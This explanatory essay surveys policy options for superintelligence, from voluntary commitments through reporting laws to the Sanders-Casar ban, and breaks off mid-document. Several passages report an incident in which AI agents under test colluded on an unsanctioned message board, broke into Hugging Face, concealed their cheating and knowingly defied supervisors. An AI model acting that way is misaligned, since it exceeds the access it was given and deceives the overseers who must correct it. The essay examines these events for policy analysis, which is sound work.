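# Should governments have a policy for superintelligence? Proposals from voluntary commitments to prohibition

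## What a superintelligence policy would be

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it. A superintelligence policy is a set of government rules meant to address such systems. The rules could range from requiring companies to describe their safety precautions to a ban enforced with prison terms. In September 2026 the subject reached the US Congress, the White House and the UN Security Council within about a week, and the governments concerned disagreed about whether to act and how.

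### Superintelligence and the AI of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term is relative, so some model will always qualify, whatever its abilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, refers instead to a level of ability, at which AI could match human reasoning in all areas. Superintelligence is above that level, as Roll Call explains in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither level has a precise threshold, and Gizmodo calls both terms nebulous in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence*.

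At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump made the terminology more confusing by signing an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as The News International reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). According to Roll Call, he said the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In US federal documents written after that date, "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean any AI, including a customer-service chatbot.

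The best models of December 2026 fall well short of superintelligence in the ordinary sense, but they have improved a lot in a year. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video games. It measures the share they complete to a professional's standard. In late 2025 the best agent completed 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI is further along in programming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies.

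People who expect superintelligence within years mostly extrapolate from two trends. The first, known as scaling laws, is that models gain general ability fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei counts over a decade of evidence for this trend and thinks another year or two of it would probably yield the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A model that writes code and runs experiments shortens the work on its successor, which then shortens the next round by even more. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that by September 2026 this loop was starting to operate across the industry, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety had relayed a forecast that gave a 50% chance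 of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

People who expect superintelligence to take much longer doubt that the current method will lead to it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2025 that large language models were overrated and headed for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The claim that they were overrated now looks wrong, but a dead end is harder to rule out. A method can improve quickly and still stop short of superintelligence, and a self-improvement loop can stall if the next model needs chips or slow experiments that better code can't replace.

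### What the rules are meant to prevent, and what they might delay

Most proposals aim to prevent two harms, humans losing control of AI systems and the systems being obtained by people who would misuse them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both raised these harms before the UN Security Council, ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down in time. Ordinary training can cause this, because developers reward models for results and a model can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not foresee. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a model that can also conceal its actions and break into other computers might be impossible to shut down.

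A small case of it occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's guess about a competitor's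 failure, though he adds that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

Catastrophic misuse is the simpler harm, in which someone gets a capable model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could put the financial sector and critical infrastructure at risk, and writes that biological risks "may soon follow". Anyone drafting a law has to consider that the two harms can begin at different times. Misuse by the public begins when the public gets access, so a check at release can catch it. The Hugging Face agents were running inside a company's own test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

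Delaying AI could postpone its benefits, mainly in medicine but also in economic growth. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a personal reason for impatience. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, also speaks of medical breakthroughs and told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call. Amodei sells the technology, so his estimate may be too optimistic. It is also hard to estimate how many cures a year's delay in AI would lose. Amodei himself says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. Unless that changes, the regulatory process may hold back new treatments more than the limits of the newest AI model do.

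### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

The first widely noticed call to slow down was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

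The letter had no effect on the pace of the industry, in The Decoder's judgment. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them for signs of dangerous behavior would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a good objection to the research half of the letter, but the letter also called for time to set up dedicated regulators, a body of auditors, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability rules. None of that required a deceptive model to study, and much of it is still missing. When the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan for outside evaluation in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it found that most of what the plan needs to work "has yet to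 be built".

The letter also made people more willing to speak in favor of slowing down. By early 2026 Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all done so, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recounted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Hassabis and Amodei supported slowing down on the condition that others did too.

Governments began with much milder measures. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments that included security testing before release. California and New York followed with reporting laws in 2025 (SB 53 and the RAISE Act), as did Illinois in early 2026 (SB 315). Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, supported all three laws, explains the choice partly by the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to regulate before anyone knows its effects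 and hardest once everyone does. In 2023 and 2024 no one could say with confidence which tests would matter. A law that made companies disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents would at least provide evidence for a stricter law later.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It has more than 134,000 signatures. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes both the pause letter and the Statement.

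In June, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for outside testing of frontier models. On 12 June, a day after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). So the US government could already restrict a model without a new AI law.

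Policy proposals came faster after the Hugging Face break-in. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the leading company should not set the pace. On 23 September Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and Amodei and Altman urged the UN Security Council to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, backed a single set of global standards, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and any new global governance structure, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. A week later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.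 The White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The Sanders-Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a different kind of legislation, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

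### Two questions and five kinds of rule

Much of this dispute conflates whether superintelligence needs rules of its own, beyond general AI law such as the European Union's AI Act, with how strict the rules should be. A person can answer these two questions in any combination. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would give a government agency means to block a model, which is strict, but it applies to large developers generally and has no separate category for superintelligence. The 2025 Statement would forbid superintelligence and would not restrict any other AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse their ban and favored "a more measured approach".

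The proposals can be grouped by strictness into five kinds. Only the first two examples in the table were in force in December 2026, the first as a promise and the second as law.

| Kind of rule | What triggers it | What a company must do | Who can stop a model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company's own signature | Nothing by law; it promises internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | Only the company | White House accord, September 2026 (Mascellino) |
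| Reporting rules | Developing a frontier model, which the law identifies mainly by training compute | Publish safety procedures, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Nobody outside the company | California's SB 53, 2025 |
| Approval before release | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, plus more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test for four listed risks, engage an independent evaluator, publish a risk report at least every six months | A government agency, directly or through a court | Framework from Anthropic, June 2026 |
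| Pause | The law's entry into force; it ends when Congress passes an AI safety law | Stop building and upgrading AI data centers | Nobody directly; the halt limits the computing power available for later models | Data center moratorium bill, S. 4214, March 2026 |
| Prohibition | Ability to match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or to disempower humanity | Neither develop nor deploy such a system | A new federal agency, which would supervise its destruction | Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 |

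FLOP here are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Anthropic's rule covers only developers that pass this threshold and meet one of the two financial tests. A start-up that trained a model this large and spent $1.2 billion a year on AI research would be covered even if it had almost no sales, but a university that trained an equally large model on a small budget would not. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

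The fourth column divides the proposals most sharply. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the two company plans from June by it. The evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's plan, while the government can under Anthropic's. The enforcement options in Anthropic's framework are still looser than aircraft certification, the comparison Amodei often makes, because the developer would not have to wait for a permit. The agency would step in if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

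The Sanders-Casar bill comes closer to a true permit. Companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. All advanced AI development would stop until the department had written its rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill therefore belongs in three rows of the table: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI, and an approval regime once the pause ends.

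## The case for no special policy

Opponents of a superintelligence policy want AI to be governed by the same laws as everything else, including those on product liability, consumer protection, fraud, contracts and criminal hacking. Where those laws leave gaps, opponents would rely on customers, investors and standards that companies write for themselves. Policy analysts have argued for this approach to new technology for over a decade, and the Trump administration has adopted much of it.

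### Innovation by default

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out the general argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can fix other problems as they arise. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that what they are building is safe. He objects that planning for every worst case prevents many of the best outcomes.

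Thierer's main example is the commercial internet, which the US government left mostly to private companies in the 1990s. But Congress did pass a special law for the internet, which weakens the example. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so the industry developed with less liability than newspapers have. Thierer's rule also has an exception for compelling evidence of serious harm, and much of the argument about superintelligence is over whether that exception applies.

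Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes a ban. He was responding to the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in early September 2026, about three weeks before they unveiled it. In the statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". He said safety research and testing should continue alongside development, and Congress should strengthen them. He also argued that China would not stop because the United States did, so a ban would give up the American lead without removing the danger.

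Castro calls the bill a sweeping ban on future advances. That fairly describes its pause on advanced development, but it is less fair to the permanent ban, which would allow medical and scientific AI that falls short of superintelligence.

### Why existing law might be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed argument against building policy around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They object to treating intelligence as a single scale on which a machine could far surpass people. They argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can limit how much power they give to an intelligent system. They also distinguish between inventing a method and adopting it. Factory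 owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly.

Adoption could be slow even if AI improves fast, so the jump in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year does not refute the case for no special policy. The Hugging Face break-in is a bigger problem for that case, because the agents involved were being tested inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had adopted them, and they took access that nobody had given them.

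Narayanan and Kapoor had already narrowed their claim by then. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, they agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, a burst of recursive self-improvement inside a company. Although they oppose drastic restrictions, they endorsed transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

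Another premise is that AI causes harm through particular uses, which the law already covers. Using a chatbot to commit fraud, for example, is still illegal. In April 2023 four US federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said jointly that existing laws apply to automated systems. Narayanan and Kapoor add a practical reason to police the use instead of the model. A model that writes an email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but the email provider can see the sender, the links and the number of recipients.

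This works well for misuse by people, but less well when a company loses control of its own system, because hacking law requires a person with a guilty mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access computers without authorization. If a developer's AI agents break into another company and no one at the developer meant them to, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge, which would leave civil lawsuits.

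Narayanan and Kapoor would also put public effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, keeping powerful models in a few hands. Nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and it makes everyone depend on a few companies not making mistakes.

An episode from December 2026 supports the case for no special policy. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld their methods. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. At a meeting that week, White House officials and AI companies repeated the government's assessment that there was no "immediate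 and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But defenders had a replacement ready only because the US standards agency had spent years preparing for a different danger, quantum computers. They might not be as prepared for a new pathogen.

The last premise is that regulation protects large companies from competition. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and testing teams over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up cannot. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) offers evidence from the European Union's data protection law. After the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers rose by about 17%.

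Financial thresholds like those in Anthropic's framework would partly answer this objection because they would exempt most start-ups. Voluntary standards deserve some of the same suspicion. The six companies that signed the White House accord include several of the most valuable in the world, and they agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Smaller rivals may then have to match standards they didn't help write.

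### The Trump administration's version

Abroad, the administration opposes new institutions for AI. All 20 members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, which Kratsios had helped to bring about, three weeks before he rejected global governance at the UN Security Council. According to Forkast, the principles advise against new regulators for AI and favor applying each sector's existing rules. Kratsios argued that governments should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The agreement is narrower than it looks, because the European Union, a G20 member, already has an AI Act and an AI Office.

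At home, the administration has tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the White House also asked Congress for legislation. Its proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy. Congress had not enacted it as of July 2026.

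Supporters of a federal override argue that fifty sets of state rules would be costly to follow and that AI is a national market. In 2024, Thierer proposed a related "learning period" in which Congress would hold off most new AI regulation. The argument for an override is stronger if a federal rule replaces the state ones. Without one, an override would simply remove the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. A broadly written override might also block some of the lawsuits that are supposed to make special rules unnecessary, because most American liability law is state law.

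### What the companies promised in 2026

The administration's substitute for regulation is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made commitments to the Biden White House, did not sign.

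Most of the text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
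- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The company chooses its own auditors, who must judge whether its controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass. If its only control against hacking were a filter designed to catch half of all attempts, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which training or release must stop, or requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

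The accord sets no penalty for a breach and, as Mascellino reported, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the job as done, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

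Defenders of self-regulation can reply that public promises have some legal force even without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has used that power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It might do the same to a company that promised an outside audit and never hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word.

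Federal oversight of the accord has been light. The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The original accord had no deadlines, so the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

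These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In early December, the deadline for hiring auditors was still weeks away, and the public had no audit results by which to judge the accord.

The public knows even less about the federal review of frontier models, a separate voluntary scheme set up under Trump's June executive order. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review's framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

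### How companies handled the 2023 promises

The commitments to the Biden White House have a longer record. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft. The companies and the White House presented the commitments as a stopgap, to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

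Companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them in search of flaws, but did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release. Ee and O'Brien pointed this out in 2023 in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* and questioned how much force the promises would have without legislation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored all 16 signatories. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

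The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The forum is also a success for voluntary action. Signatories of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) promised to establish or join such a body, and four of them launched the forum within five days of the first announcement.

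Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must therefore have averaged a little over half. Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord, scored zero.

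These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft in detail. Some signatories do little model development, so they had few model weights to protect. Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly say that a low score does not prove a company broke its promises. A high score is also only weak evidence that the promises worked, because the company might have done the same things without them. After more than a year, outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their word, which is a serious weakness in a system that depends on reputation.

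Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit the kind of company making them and let the public verify them. They suggested, for example, that each company report publicly after six months on what it had done. The 2026 accord is better targeted because it covers training and deploying frontier models, but it is hardly more specific and still gives the public no way to check the results.

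### California's suit and the limits of liability

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Under negligence law, a court can hold a company responsible for a harm it could have foreseen and did not take reasonable care to prevent, even if nobody there intended the harm. This kind of argument avoids the problem with hacking law because it does not require finding an employee who meant to break in.

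Evidence about what OpenAI knew could therefore matter a great deal. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account holds up in court, it would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

Courts may find it harder to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, since the industry has few settled standards. Supporters of existing law have a good answer in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. Judges can thus require more care than an industry usually takes, without waiting for a legislature. The minimum standards due under the accord in January 2027 might also help courts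 decide what counts as reasonable.

A court that finds against a company can order it to pay and to change its practices. But courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and their orders bind only the parties to the case. They are also slow. California filed its suit about four months after the break-in, and large cases often take years. Amodei warned of a more dangerous swarm of agents in 6 to 12 months.

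Liability also works less well when the possible harm is very large. It encourages companies to be careful because they expect to pay for the damage they cause, but no company can pay more than it has, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Spending $50 billion to remove the risk would benefit society but leave the company's shareholders worse off.

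Defenders of the existing system point out that investors and customers can punish a company long before a court does. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"; preparing to sell shares gave the company a reason to put the danger in writing. This pressure is real, but investors mostly care about losses to the company, so Shavell's problem applies to them too.

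Courts could do more within existing law if they treated small accidents as warnings of large ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when a minor harm reveals the risk of a harm too large for anyone to compensate. The Hugging Face break-in, which did little economic damage, resembles the cases he has in mind. But his proposal would stretch current doctrine. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has held that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The Court allows a higher ratio when especially bad conduct causes only a small loss, but it has not said how much higher.

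## The case for reporting rules

Courts, investors and customers can react only to dangers they know about, and in 2026 most of what the public knew about accidents inside AI companies came from the companies themselves. Supporters of reporting rules want the law to make companies disclose this information. Most of them accept that nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work, and they treat this as a reason to start collecting evidence.

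### The argument from uncertainty

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest version of the case. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They begin with four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI at least as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, might really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
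3. A technology with military uses on that scale will end up under some government oversight, whatever anyone prefers.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for competent oversight.

If these are right, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to regulate in a hurry, with few experts and little information. But if it writes detailed rules now, it will probably aim them at the wrong thing. Congress did this in 1992, when it passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Some measures, though, would make AI safer with almost no harm to innovation. Winter and Bullock want governments to adopt those immediately and build the capacity to do more. They call this "optionality" because it keeps later choices open, and "radical" because, given the stakes, they would spend almost unlimited public money on such measures, even on one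 with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

Winter and Bullock answer advocates of permissionless innovation, such as Thierer, by comparing AI to nuclear technology. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, though the case against overregulating nuclear power may be strong. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who want no special rules for AI tacitly expect it to stay much less powerful than nuclear weapons. This seems true of Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity.

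The program's main attraction is that people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can still agree on it. The case for it depends heavily on the claim that the measures would barely slow innovation. The best evidence for this claim is a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to email safety test results and details of their security to the Commerce Department every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea.

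Their recommendations go well beyond reporting:

- Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Independent audits would be the next step.
- Employees could report a serious danger to a federal agency without retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would do this.
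- Congress would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, into law and give it more money.
- The government would write security standards for AI companies and could make them a condition of federal contracts.
- Agencies would hire far more AI experts, perhaps with a reserve corps from industry for emergencies, and share test results with allies.
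- Agencies, rather than legislatures, would define terms such as "frontier model", so that the definitions could keep up with the technology.

For now they reject a ban on AI research, a licensing system like the one for new drugs, a treaty against frontier development and a moratorium on data centers. They also oppose a broad federal override of state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. They don't propose wider emergency powers for the president, partly because they think the government abused emergency powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation with the Pentagon.

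"For now" is vague. Winter and Bullock say that real regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they do not say what evidence would show that these conditions had been met. Two people could accept their essay and still disagree in December 2026 about whether real regulation had become necessary.

### What the laws require

Four jurisdictions have rules roughly like this. California was the first of the three American states to adopt them, and the other two copied much of its law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies.

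A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it adds safeguards and how it protects its model weights. The developer decides what to promise in the framework, but must then keep those promises. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

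"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

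New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than California does and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That office and the state attorney general share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

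Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the penalties and start dates, and Particle News reported the bill's 72-hour deadline. AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does* lists New York's penalties.

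| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| What the company discloses | Public safety framework; public report with each new model | Same | Same, with yearly outside audits of compliance | Detailed framework and model report, mainly for the regulator |
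| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; law enforcement must also hear of imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff only | General state labor law | Legal protection and an internal reporting channel | Protection for reporting breaches of the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
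| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The European deadlines come from a Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. For example, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Winter and Bullock think the European approach suits sensitive information, because a regulator can ask for details a company could not safely publish. The states' approach lets academics and campaigners check the documents too.

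The European rules are also stricter than ordinary reporting rules, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

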